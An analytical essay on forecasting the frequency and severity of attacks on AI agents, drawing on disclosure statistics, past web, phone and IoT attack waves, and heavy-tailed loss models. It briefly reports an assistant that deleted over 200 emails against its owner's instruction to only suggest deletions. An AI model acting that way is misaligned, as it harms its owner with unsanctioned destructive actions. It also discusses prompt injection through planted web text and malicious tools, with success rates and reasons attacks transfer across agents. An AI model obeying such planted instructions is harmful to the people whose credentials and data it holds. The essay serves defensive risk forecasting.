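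Google's figures are the strongest evidence that the volume of disclosures matters. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so flaws first exploited after a patch was out rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Even allowing for rounding, that number at least doubled, and these are the flaws that public disclosure can help attackers exploit. Google also found that high-risk disclosures grew faster than the total, from 131 in January to 350 in August, so some of the extra disclosures were serious.

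Cornelißen, citing The Register, reports that VulnCheck's share of disclosed flaws that are exploited was still about 1.4% in mid-November, with 1,363 exploited flaws for the year. A constant share, which is sometimes taken as reassuring, means that exploited flaws are rising as fast as disclosures (a b of 1). The count for the first half was 495, so the remaining 868 would come to almost 200 a month, more than double the earlier rate. But the two counts may follow different rules, and the November figure may include flaws whose exploitation began before 2026. Expel's 4.2% for AI products isn't comparable with VulnCheck's share because Expel accepts much weaker evidence of exploitation.

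### Attacker capacity and late evidence

More disclosed flaws may not lead to more attacks. Talos plausibly argues that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can reuse the same ones against many organisations, as Hinton reports. If so, a thousand more flaws in Windows would change little. By Talos's count, attackers had exploited three of Microsoft's 975 advisories in September and one of its 1,415 in October. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%. This is close to the rate for all flaws, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. In August, CVE records rose by 26%, but the number of flaws that Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) rated as high-impact fell by 14%.

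People find evidence of exploitation late. Talos reported the single exploited flaw in Microsoft's October release on the day the patches came out, when only attacks before the patch could have been known. Among the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to first evidence of exploitation was 80 days. Nearly half of the CVE records published in 2026 are less than 100 days old, so no list can yet include later attacks on those flaws.

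The growth of the KEV catalogue fits this reply. Cisco Talos reported that additions were up 13% at mid-year, apparently against the first half of 2025, and they were up 37% by September. By 27 November there had been 324 additions, roughly 46% more than in the same part of 2025, which had about 222 if that year's additions were spread evenly. Growth would speed up like this if exploitation were following disclosure with a delay, but it could also have sped up because CISA worked faster after its June directive.

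The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which Garrity takes as a sign that attackers are moving faster. But rapid growth in new CVE records can also lower the median, even if attackers take as long as before, because a larger share of the flaws they could choose from is new.

Garrity also compared flaws over an equal follow-up period, and the number exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and about 200 in the first half of 2026. This is the best evidence that exploitation depends on attackers' capacity and not on the supply of flaws. It is weakened, however, because much of the growth in supply in that half-year came from GitHub's old advisories, and attackers would be unlikely to rush to use flaws that had been public for years. The surge in newly found flaws in Microsoft and Oracle products came after that half-year. Garrity also warns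 that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication.

The same count for the second half of 2026 should therefore be much more informative. About 89,000 new records are expected in that period. If about 0.57% of them are exploited within 31 days, as in the first half, the count would be about 510. If attackers' capacity is the limit, it should stay near 200. VulnCheck could publish a first version in early 2027, but it would be worth waiting a few more months for late reports.

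For agent software, the starting point for a forecast depends on which list of exploited flaws the forecaster uses. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026, nearly 6% of VulnCheck's total, while CISA's notices for the same months list five in agent software. VulnCheck's category is broader and includes tools for building models and distributing computing work. But its canaries also detected attackers stealing credentials and installing cryptocurrency miners through two Langflow flaws that CISA had not listed when Garrity wrote. A forecaster who relied only on CISA's KEV catalogue would have missed these attacks, even though CISA had listed Langflow and this kind of flaw before.

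## What did forecasts of web and mobile attacks get right and wrong?

Nobody can fully score the forecasts of 2026 yet because evidence of exploitation arrives late, but two earlier waves are old enough to score. Website flaws began to fill the CVE catalogue around 2004, and from about 2011 security companies warned of an epidemic of phone malware. The Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked cameras and home routers, is a useful third case because disclosures gave almost no warning of it.

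### Web flaws and the attacks that followed

Three types of web flaw multiplied in the early 2000s. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a website's database queries. Cross-site scripting (XSS) runs the attacker's code in the browsers of a site's visitors. PHP remote file inclusion makes a web server run a file from elsewhere on the internet. Christey and Martin sorted the CVE records of 2001 to 2006 by type in MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2007).

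| Type of flaw | 2001 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 31 | 278 | 728 | 1,282 |
| SQL injection | 6 | 142 | 588 | 944 |
| PHP remote file inclusion | 1 | 36 | 96 | 913 |
| Buffer overflow (a memory error) | 279 | 392 | 445 | 541 |
| All records | 1,432 | 2,546 | 4,559 | 6,944 |

The three web types rose from 3% of all records to 45% in five years. Christey and Martin's main explanations were that beginners could test for these flaws by typing a few characters, and that the internet was full of free web programs by inexperienced authors, some with hardly any users. Neither has much to do with attackers. Consistent with this, the three types made up only 6% of the 2006 records in operating system vendors' advisories, which cover widely used software, but 54% of all other records that year. A forecaster in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that the increase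 came mostly from hobbyists finding flaws in other hobbyists' software.

Attackers did use the flaws, but the lag between disclosures and attacks varied by type. There was no lag for PHP remote file inclusion. Christey and Martin found solid evidence on vendors' support forums that attackers were already using it regularly to take over web servers. They also saw signs that people who deface websites had started to research and publish flaws themselves, so some vulnerability records may have resulted from attacks instead of giving warning of them.

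There was more warning before the mass SQL injection attacks. The number of SQL injection records first passed 100 in 2004, and that September an attacker used the technique to steal card data from the payment processor CardSystems. The number of records quadrupled in 2005, about three years before the mass attacks of early 2008, when automated campaigns planted malicious code on hundreds of thousands of web pages.

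The CVE records did not cover most of the software hit by the 2008 SQL injection campaigns. The catalogue included only distributed software, and many of the victims ran pages written for a single site. One generic query worked on all of them because they used the same kind of database and their programmers had made the same mistake. Counting SQL injection records could therefore show that the mistake was common, but it was a poor way to predict who would be attacked.

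XSS was the most common type of vulnerability, but it led to no comparable wave of server takeovers. Its best-known mass attack, the Samy worm, spread through about a million MySpace profiles in October 2005 and did little more than add its author to people's friend lists. The flaw was in MySpace's own website, so the catalogue didn't include it either.

Christey and Martin also predicted in 2007 that reports of a fourth type, cross-site request forgery (CSRF), would rise significantly once researchers looked for it. In a CSRF attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. CSRF accounted for only five records in 2006, although professional testers regularly found it in their clients' software. Christey said in Dark Reading's *Beware of the Quiet Ones* that researchers who publish flaws "just aren't looking" for it. Reports did rise, to hundreds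 a year, but no attack wave on the scale of 2008 followed, so a forecast of mass attacks based on that prediction would have been wrong. In 2017 the web security project OWASP dropped CSRF from its list of the ten main web risks because many programming frameworks had built in a defence.

Hijacked websites mostly harmed their visitors, through drive-by downloads, in which a page exploits a flaw in the visitor's browser to install malware without asking. Google began looking for such pages in mid-2006. *The Ghost in the Browser* (2007) reports that its researchers narrowed several billion web addresses down to 4.5 million for close analysis and found that about 450,000 launched drive-by downloads. A 2008 post by Provos, *All Your iFrame Are Point to Us*, reported more than three million such addresses on over 180,000 websites. The data was collected over ten months, according to the paper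 behind the post, *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us*, by Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues.

These figures can't be used to measure a growth rate because the two searches covered different periods and probably different numbers of pages. The units are also easy to confuse. A headline about the 2007 paper reported 450,000 addresses as 450,000 websites. At the later ratio of about 17 addresses per site, the number of websites would have been nearer 27,000.

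Criminals then packaged browser exploits into kits they rented to each other. The kits faded after about 2016, after the creator of the Blackhole kit was arrested in 2013 and its successor, Angler, disappeared in 2016. Browsers had also begun to update themselves and to block the Java and Flash plug-ins the kits depended on. Adobe still patched more than 200 Flash flaws in 2016, so many flaws were being disclosed while the attacks were dying out.

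### Phones and the epidemic that stayed small

The first phone worm, Cabir, appeared in 2004 as a harmless demonstration. In 2006 the security company Kaspersky identified RedBrowser, which made phones send text messages to premium-rate numbers. By 2011 the warnings were more urgent. iTnews wrote in *How bad is mobile malware?* (2011) that "the tipping point is near". That July, *Mobile Malware Madness, and How to Cap the Mad Hatters* (2011) cited a 400% rise in Android malware in six months and predicted a more advanced wave "with botnet tendencies to hijack and control devices". West (2012), in *Malware threats targeting mobile devices doubled in 2011*, reported a study's claim that attackers had already shifted their attention from PCs and websites to phones.

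Many of these warnings relied on counts of malware samples, which are distinct malicious files. The network equipment maker Juniper's collection of Android samples grew from 400 in mid-2011 to 13,302 seven months later. But one criminal can produce thousands of samples by making small changes to the same program, and a sample counts even if it never reached a victim.

In *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild*, Felt, Finifter and colleagues (2011) examined attackers' motives. They collected all 46 known malware families for iPhones, Android and Symbian (Nokia's system) that spread between January 2009 and June 2011. Of these, 28 collected information about the user and 24 made premium-rate calls or sent premium-rate messages. Felt and colleagues argued that phones could completely remove the premium-rate incentive by asking the user to approve each premium-rate message. They also predicted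 that malware written for amusement would become less important and that password theft would increase.

These predictions did well. Android began warning users about premium messages in 2014, according to Google's *Android Security 2015 Year In Review* (2016), and by 2015 this kind of fraud was very rare outside a few countries such as Vietnam. Some criminals instead began charging victims through mobile operators' web billing, which needs no text message. Password theft also appeared, with one app intercepting login codes for a large Russian bank on nearly 100,000 phones.

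The scale of infection was much harder to predict, and even measurements of it differed by a factor of about 600.

| Measurement | Period | What counted as infected | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever and colleagues | April–June 2012 | Looked up an internet domain known to serve phone malware | Under 0.0009% |
| Lever's restatement | Same data | Same | 0.015% |
| Truong and colleagues | 2013 | Had a known malicious app (Android only) | 0.26–0.28% |
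| Alcatel-Lucent | Late 2013 | Suspicious network traffic | 0.55% |
| Lever | November 2014 | Looked up a known malware domain | 0.0064% |
| Google | 2014 | Had a "potentially harmful" app (Android only) | Under 1% |
| Google | 2015 | Same | Under 0.5% |

The lowest figure comes from *The Core of the Matter* (Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013), which found 3,492 infected devices out of about 380 million in three weeks of traffic from a large US mobile operator. That total exceeds the US population, and the researchers almost certainly counted each phone many times because they could not recognise it from one day to the next. *Characterizing Malicious Traffic on Cellular Networks* (Lever, 2017) divided the same 3,492 by the average of 23 million devices, which gives a rate 17 times higher. That rate may be too high, because the 3,492 could also include the same infected phone on several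 days.

Lever and colleagues could detect only malware that was already known. They also found that about 8% of iPhones, and nearly the same share of other phones, contacted internet hosts with a bad reputation, and a less careful forecaster could have counted all of those phones as infected.

*The Company You Keep* (Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2013) checked which apps were installed on 55,000 Android devices and found roughly 150 infected, a rate about 300 times the original one. The highest precise figure, in The Fonecast's *Over 11 million mobile devices are infected with malware*, came from Alcatel-Lucent, whose subsidiary sold tools for detecting infections. Google's figures are averages or upper limits, and they include nuisance apps as well as apps that steal.

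Verizon, a US operator that also publishes a yearly report on data breaches, sided with the sceptics in April 2015, calling mobile threats "overblown" (Verizon (2015)). According to SecurityWeek, it found serious malware on 0.03% of the smartphones on its network in an average week. Dark Reading's *Verizon DBIR* gives a rate of 0.68% for all infections, mostly unwanted advertising software. It also reports about 100 infected phones a week out of tens of millions, which is too low to fit either percentage.

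People who warned of an epidemic did not define the term, so whether they were wrong depends on what it means. The number of malware samples grew 33-fold in seven months of 2011, but no measured infection rate grew at a similar pace. According to Google (2015), the rate of harmful installations fell by nearly half during 2014. Among phones that installed apps only from Google's store, the share with a harmful app was under 0.15% in 2014 and 0.08% in 2018 (Google's *Android Security 2018 Year in Review*). But Google was protecting more than a billion devices, so a rate of 0.5% still means about five million phones. A forecast needs to specify whether it predicts a rate or a number of victims, because the two can give opposite impressions of the same year.

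Disclosure counts would not have helped forecast Android infections. Google released 173 security patches for Android in 2015, up from 79 in 2014, and attributes the rise mainly to a new bug bounty programme. Over the same period the infection rate was flat or falling.

The largest outbreak that Google described in 2015 did not begin with a recorded vulnerability. Ghost Push, a family of malicious apps, reached up to four million phones, mainly through a company that delivered software updates for phone makers in Southeast Asia and was also paid to install apps remotely. Google logged 3.5 billion attempts to install it, or at least 875 per affected phone, because faulty software kept retrying.

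### Stagefright and the spyware that did arrive

In July 2015 a researcher at the security company Zimperium announced several flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes video and audio. A message containing a malicious video could be enough to attack a phone. A widely repeated claim was that 95% of Android devices were vulnerable. eWeek's *Android Stagefright Flaw Puts Hundreds of Millions of Users at Risk* reported that Google had patched its own code within 48 hours, but that phone makers took a long time to pass patches on. The researcher estimated that makers still supported only 20% of the Android devices in use.

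No mass attack using Stagefright has come to light, though a forecaster who knew all this would have had good reason to expect a disaster. In a review published in April 2016, Google said that demonstrations had worked and that criminals' toolkits reportedly included Stagefright exploits, but that it knew of no successful attack on a real user.

*Some Thoughts on "Emerging Threats"* (Ludwig, 2016), written by Android's head of security at the time, compared the headlines about three famous Android flaws with Google's measurements.

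| Flaw | Share of devices said to be at risk | Peak exploitation that Google measured |
|---|---|---|
| Master Key (2013) | 99% | Fewer than 8 in a million installations |
| Fake ID (2014) | 82% | Fewer than 1 in a million installations |
| Stagefright (2015) | 95% | None confirmed by May 2016 |

Google has an interest in reporting low numbers, and its method can miss attacks. It detects some attacks with logging code that it adds to Android with each patch, so this code can't detect attacks on unpatched phones. A broad campaign would also have hit patched phones and shown up in the logs, but an attack on a few chosen people could easily have gone undetected.

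Targeted spyware caused this kind of harm. In July 2015 someone leaked the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance tools to governments. The files included working code for an Android flaw that Google had patched in 2012, and Google then saw attackers try to use it. In August 2016 researchers found that someone had tried to use Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates through three previously unknown iPhone flaws. In 2019 WhatsApp said that attackers had used a flaw in its calling feature to target about 1,400 people.

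Those 1,400 people were roughly one in a million of WhatsApp's users, so even a perfect count of infected phones would hardly have changed, though the harm to the journalists and activists among them could be very serious. The surveys also focused on other threats. Felt and colleagues left out spyware that one person installs on another's phone, and they included a malware family only if at least two antivirus companies had confirmed it. That rule was sensible for studying mass crime, but it excludes a tool that its makers use on a few people and try to keep secret.

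### Mirai, a wave without a rise in disclosures

In 2015 Marc Spitler, who co-wrote Verizon's breach report, told Dark Reading that criminals take over computers to send spam or launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. He said they "aren't going to do that with mobile or Internet of Things" devices. The next edition, Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2016), said that readers who wanted to hear that the Internet of Things was "coming to kill us all" would be disappointed. It was published on 26 April, according to Cooley's *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2016).

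Mirai appeared about three months later. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, tried around sixty factory-set usernames and passwords, and took over every device that accepted one. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. In October 2016 it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, making Twitter, Netflix and many other services hard to reach for much of a day.

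The 2016 edition was narrowly correct, since it said that Verizon had little data on such devices as a way into organisations, and Mirai used them to attack from outside. Spitler's statement was more specific and was wrong. Verizon had looked at hijacked devices in botnets for its 2015 report, but it misjudged how profitable they could be. Mirai's creators, who pleaded guilty in 2017, made money by renting out the network and by extorting companies that host websites.

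Counting disclosures would not have forecast Mirai any better. Christey and Martin's category for default or built-in passwords had 135 of the 18,809 CVE records from 2001 to 2006, or 0.7%. Mirai needed only a large number of devices with the same old flaw. Scanning the internet for devices that accepted a factory password would have been a far better measurement. The equivalent for agents is counting the MCP servers that offer their tools without requiring a credential.

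### Why some waves came and others did not

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users go unharmed each year when nearly all of them have some weakness. They argued that an attack on millions of people has to be profitable on average, not just succeed against some of them. For example, knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth.

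The argument fits in one line. If an attacker tries N targets, the profit is

profit = N × (s × g − c) − F,

where s is the share of attempts that succeed, g the average gain from a success, c the cost of each attempt and F the fixed cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. Suppose that each dog's name costs $1 to find, that it opens one account in 1,000, and that an opened account yields $500. The attacker gains 50 cents per user and spends a dollar, so attacking more people only increases the loss.

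The formula explains much of the difference between the waves. In the SQL injection campaigns, a program could try each site for almost nothing, and one query worked on thousands of sites. Mirai had a low c and a very low F. A phone attack usually needed a user to install a malicious app, so s was tiny. A Stagefright exploit had to be tailored to the device, and Google counted more than 60,000 Android models, so F was high for each group of victims. In targeted spyware, g is so large that a government will pay all of F to reach one person.

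In 2015, Verizon gave a similar explanation for phones, saying they held little of value and wired networks had better things to steal (IT Business Edge, *Verizon on Mobile Security Threats*, 2015). That seems less convincing now that people bank on their phones, and infection rates in Google's store still fell after 2015. Profit alone therefore doesn't fully explain the waves.

| Factor | Websites (2008) | Android phones (to 2015) | Mirai's devices (2016) | AI agents (2026) |
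|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's profit per victim | Low, at almost no cost | Low after the premium-message warning | Low, at almost no cost | Possibly high |
| Uniformity of targets | High | Low | High | High for models, low for permissions |
| Control of distribution | None | Strong in the official store | None | Weak |
| Speed of updates | Slow | Slow | Almost none | Fast if hosted, slow otherwise |
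| Mass attacks | Yes | Few | Yes | Few known so far |

Phones had slow updates, like the other two, but saw few mass exploits, so slow patching alone doesn't seem to be enough for a wave. Phones differed from the other two in their low uniformity and strong control of distribution, but three cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

### How AI agents score on each factor

The potential for profit suggests there will be more attacks. An agent may hold passwords, read its owner's mail or spend money, so one success can be worth more than a hijacked camera. Attempts also cost little, because text on a web page can reach every agent that visits. *BrowseSafe++* found that untuned injections succeeded 0.49% to 4.00% of the time. At those rates, the average success must be worth about 25 to 200 times the cost of an attempt for the attacker to break even, which is easy when an attempt costs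 a fraction of a cent.

AI is also cutting the fixed cost of developing an exploit. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues in which lower development costs make it worthwhile to attack thousands of niche programs that used to be safe because they had few users. If each victim yields $10, an attacker needs 5,000 victims to recover a development cost of $50,000, but only ten to recover $100.

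Still, researchers have found few attacks planted on the web, and those are crude. Florêncio and Herley's question applies to agents too, and I would look for the answer in what happens after an agent obeys a planted instruction. Most agents probably can't move money without their owner's approval, and an attacker can't see from outside which ones can. If that is what holds attackers back, their average gain per attack will jump when owners let agents make payments without approval, even if the number of disclosed flaws stays the same.

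It is harder to judge how uniform agents are. They run on many frameworks, but those frameworks rely on a small number of models, and in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests the success of an attack depended mainly on the model. The same malicious sentence may therefore work on agents at two companies that have only their model in common. In this respect, agents resemble the websites of 2008 more than the phones of 2015. The comparison fails on permissions, which differ between agents, so the same sentence may make one agent print nonsense and another send out a customer list. A forecaster should expect attempts to spread as widely as Mirai's, but with very uneven results.

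The open distribution of agent add-ons also suggests more attacks. There is fairly strong evidence from phones that controlling distribution helps. Google found that devices allowing apps from outside its store were about ten times as likely to have a harmful app. Felt and colleagues found that Apple's reviewers had approved none of the malware they surveyed, whereas Symbian's weaker signing process had let through almost a third of the Symbian malware. People mostly install agent add-ons and MCP servers from open registries, as the tampered Codex add-on showed.

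Agent vendors could run reviewed stores, as phone companies do. This would stop some malicious tools, but a store can't review the emails and web pages that an agent reads while it works. Even on phones, control of distribution failed when distributors could be paid to carry malware, as with Ghost Push.

Hosted agents get their fixes all at once, which suggests that attacks on them will be short and have fewer victims. Website owners in 2008 and phone makers in 2015 couldn't update everyone that way. Self-hosted software such as Langflow is more like the websites of 2008, because fixes reach its users more slowly.

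Google could also clean up infected phones remotely, and it cut the number of phones with the Russian banking app by 80% in 11 weeks. The host of an agent can do something similar by cancelling tokens, but nobody can do it for agents that thousands of companies run themselves.

Updates also can't protect against prompt injection as well as they did against CSRF. Both attacks make a program with the user's authority carry out someone else's request. Frameworks could defend against CSRF by attaching to each genuine request a secret value that a malicious page could not guess. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to mark which words in a model's input come from its owner.

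The old waves are an imperfect guide for two more reasons. Mass attacks using SQL injection began about three years after the first disclosures, but attackers targeted one Langflow flaw about 20 hours after its advisory, so a forecaster can't count on years of warning. Agent compromises are also harder to measure. Google was running 400 million security scans a day on phones by the end of 2015, so we know that the predicted epidemic stayed small. No company or agency scans agents on that scale, so people could argue for years about whether a forecast of an agent epidemic came true without being able to settle it.

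## How can the severity of compromises be forecast?

The number of agent compromises is a poor guide to total harm, because one very large case can do more harm than all the others combined. Severity therefore needs a separate forecast. Public records contain severity scores for flaws and, much less often, figures for victims' losses, and a forecast can draw on both.

### Severity scores and losses

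A CVSS score rates a flaw in general, while loss is the money, records or people that one attack affects. The same flaw can therefore cause no loss for one owner and make another lose a whole customer database.

CVSS scores are a weak guide even to which flaws attackers will use. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took 38,368 CVE records published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed their scores as they stood 30 days after publication. Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of these flaws to its KEV catalogue. The 5% of flaws with the highest CVSS scores, 1,919 in all, included five of the 40, while a random selection of that size would have included about two. The 1,919 flaws with the highest EPSS scores included 16.

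One problem is that CVSS gives many flaws the same score. Flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the list, so the tie-breaking rule, which favoured earlier publication, determined most of it. Even with the best possible tie-breaking, CVSS would have caught only nine. The test excludes 92 flaws that CISA had listed by day 30, so it covers only the slower cases. For flaws published in early 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 and EPSS caught three, which is too few to rank the two systems.

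Scoring systems also disagree with each other. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski et al., 2025) compared four of them on 600 Microsoft flaws. According to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), only five flaws were in the top 100 of every system. Attackers were exploiting 13 of the 600 flaws, and 12 of those had CVSS scores above 7. However, more than half of all CVE records score 7.0 or higher, so a high score does little to single out exploited flaws.

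Neither study measured loss, but there is good reason to expect CVSS scores to be even more weakly linked to it, because a published score does not include the size of the victim. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) examined 956 breaches of personal data, mostly in the US, between 2000 and November 2008. The largest losses grew with the number of employees S roughly as S^1.3, so an organisation ten times as big could lose about 20 times as many records. Maillart and Sornette also inferred that, once attackers are inside, stealing many records takes little more effort than stealing a few.

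The score distinguishes even less for agents, since most MCP flaws are in the top two severity bands and an attack that involves no CVE record has no score.

### Heavy tails in data breaches

Data breaches are the best-studied cyber losses, and their sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large cases make up much of the total. In Maillart and Sornette's data, the retailer TJX lost more than 90 million records and the payment processor CardSystems 40 million. For breaches of at least 70,000 records, the chance that one reached size V fell as

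P(size ≥ V) = (70,000 / V)^0.7.

Under this formula, called a power law or Pareto distribution, about 4% of such breaches reach 7 million records and 0.8% reach 70 million.

A smaller exponent, usually written α, means a heavier tail and so more huge losses. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the recorded cases keeps jumping as larger ones arrive. Maillart and Sornette calculate that total losses then grow roughly as the number of events to the power 1.4, so doubling the number of breaches would multiply the number of stolen records by about 2.6.

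In *Hype and heavy tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest fitted more than 20 distributions to the sizes of 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015. Only the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, passed their statistical test. It has a heavy tail too, but its average is finite. However, the largest breaches, which matter most for forecasting severity, deviated from the fitted line. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a log-normal and a power law with an upper limit fitted the tail equally well.

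The financial cost of a breach is harder to measure than the number of records affected. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) put the cost of a typical breach at about $200,000 and found that most cyber events cost less than 0.4% of a company's annual revenue. The study's author, Sasha Romanosky, told NetDiligence (2015) that the average is "very misleading" because a few breaches, such as those at Target and Home Depot, cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimates also depend on which losses they include. eWeek cites a Deloitte estimate of $150 million that includes lost customers and damage to the brand.

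Edwards and colleagues applied two cost models to the same forecast of breaches and projected a three-year cost of $4 billion with one and $179 billion with the other. An error that large in the cost model could outweigh any error in the number of breaches. A forecaster who needs a dollar figure should collect data on dollar losses directly instead of multiplying the number of records by a price per record.

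### Are large losses getting larger?

Maillart and Sornette found that breaches became much more frequent until July 2006 but that the mix of sizes stayed the same. Edwards and colleagues found no growth in size or frequency in the ten years they studied. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015), Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette concluded that large breaches were getting larger. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) used notices published by US state attorneys general and corrected for late reports.

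| Study | Shape of the tail | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Power law, α = 0.7 ± 0.1 | Sizes stable, number rising until 2006 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Power law with a maximum, α about 0.47 | Large breaches growing |
| Edwards and colleagues | Log-normal | No growth in size or number |
| *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* | Log-normal or capped power law | Hacks growing, other types flat |
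| *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* | Counts by severity level | Stable before 2020, then rising at all levels |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examined different parts of the size distribution. Edwards and colleagues tested whether the whole distribution had shifted, while the two studies that found growth focused on the largest breaches, which can grow even if the typical breach stays the same size. Heavy tails can also make breaches appear to be growing, because a longer record is more likely to include an extremely large one. Edwards and colleagues noticed that yearly averages seemed to rise after 2013, but monthly and quarterly averages showed no clear trend.

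The result for hacks is the most relevant to agent compromises, since every compromise has an attacker. It supports allowing for at least modest growth.

The older studies also made forecasts that can now be checked. In September 2015, Edwards and colleagues gave a 53.6% chance of a US breach of at least 10 million records within a year, and a 25.7% chance of one of at least 80 million within three years. Two weeks later, the credit bureau Experian disclosed the theft of about 15 million people's data. In September 2016, Yahoo disclosed the theft of some 500 million customers' login details. A breach of at least 80 million records was not very surprising given the 25.7% forecast, but Yahoo's was about six times that size.

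Wheatley and colleagues were less accurate about the largest possible breach. They estimated it at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half over five years, but Yahoo disclosed a larger breach within 16 months. By 2019, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* put the maximum in the tens of billions of records. A maximum estimated from past breaches mostly reflects the largest breach so far.

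### A worked example

Suppose that 50 agent compromises a year each cost at least m = $1 million, and that their losses follow a power law:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α.

With α = 1.1, the chance that one loss exceeds $100 million is 0.01^1.1, or 0.63%. The chance of at least one such loss among 50 independent compromises in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0063)^50, or about 27%. With α = 0.8, these chances rise to 2.5% and about 72%.

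*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, so the table also includes α = 0.65. The table caps each loss at $10 billion to keep the averages finite.

| α | Median loss | Average loss | Chance of a loss above $100 million | Chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $7 million | 27% | 2.5% |
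| 0.8 | $2.4 million | $28 million | 72% | 18% |
| 0.65 | $2.9 million | $70 million | 92% | 43% |

The median loss hardly changes between the rows, while the average rises tenfold. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the number of compromises and the typical loss but expect yearly totals of $350 million and $3.5 billion.

### Why small samples cannot settle α

The usual estimate of α from n losses above m is

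α = n / (ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)),

and its standard error is about α/√n. Suppose a year's 50 losses give an estimate of 0.95. The standard error is 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 1.21. Across that interval, the chance of a loss above $100 million in the next year goes from 88% down to 17%.

Narrowing the interval to 0.8–1.1 would take about 150 losses, three years' worth in this example, with a reliable dollar figure for each. Banks have much more data, but their estimates of α are also uncertain. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes a study of banks' operational losses in eight business lines. Six of the eight estimates of α were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1.

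More data would not remove two other sources of error. The first is the choice of threshold, because the formula holds only above some threshold and the estimate can change with it. The second is that large losses are more likely than small ones to become public. Maillart and Sornette suspected that their catalogue lacked a huge number of small thefts. If the share of losses reported keeps rising with size above the threshold, the tail will look heavier than it is.

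A forecaster can account for uncertainty about α by weighting several values. Equal weights on 1.1 and 0.8 give about a 50% chance of a loss above $100 million. This estimate is less precise than the estimate from either value alone, but it more fairly reflects what 50 losses can support.

### What makes an agent compromise severe

The loss from one compromise can be roughly written as

L = min(R, v × T),

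where R is the value that the agent's credentials can reach, v is the speed at which the attacker can take or destroy it, and T is the time until someone stops the attack. Permissions set R. An agent that can approve a $10,000 payment every second would empty a $2 million account in 200 seconds, before most companies could react to an alert. When v is that high, faster detection helps little, and the best way to reduce the loss is to reduce R.

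Agents can do damage quickly by accident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails after losing track of its owner's instruction to only suggest deletions.

There is little measured evidence that wider permissions lead to larger losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, but the agent's level of tool access is unknown in all of them. The registry does record autonomy. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, 8% of the records for assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those for fully autonomous agents.

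Most of that gap comes from how people learned of the events. Real attacks or accidents made up 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents, but seven of the 83 for assistants. The other assistant records were researchers' findings, which rarely involve harm to anyone. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the share of records with harm was 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

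The route of attack seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran five current models on them. Depending on the model, the reported harm occurred in 49% to 73% of runs when the cause was a malicious or altered tool, and in 0% to 28% when it was planted text. Requiring the user's confirmation or tracking where data flowed reduced these rates to zero for all five models in the replications that had those defences. The results show how often harm occurred, not how large the losses were, but they suggest forecasting severity separately for each route.

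### Losses that arrive together

The worked example assumed that the 50 losses were independent, but agents share models, frameworks and hosting companies, so one flaw or stolen key can affect many owners at once.

Suppose instead that the 50 compromises come in five campaigns of ten victims, and that every victim of a campaign loses the same amount. With α = 0.8, the chance of any loss above $100 million falls from 72% to 12%. But a year with one such loss would have at least ten, for a total of more than $1 billion. The average number of such losses per year is about 1.3 in both cases. If losses are clustered, several years without a large loss are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

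In August 2025, attackers used login tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the company Salesloft, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators said more than 700 organisations might be affected. Each customer's own security made little difference, because the tokens were valid.

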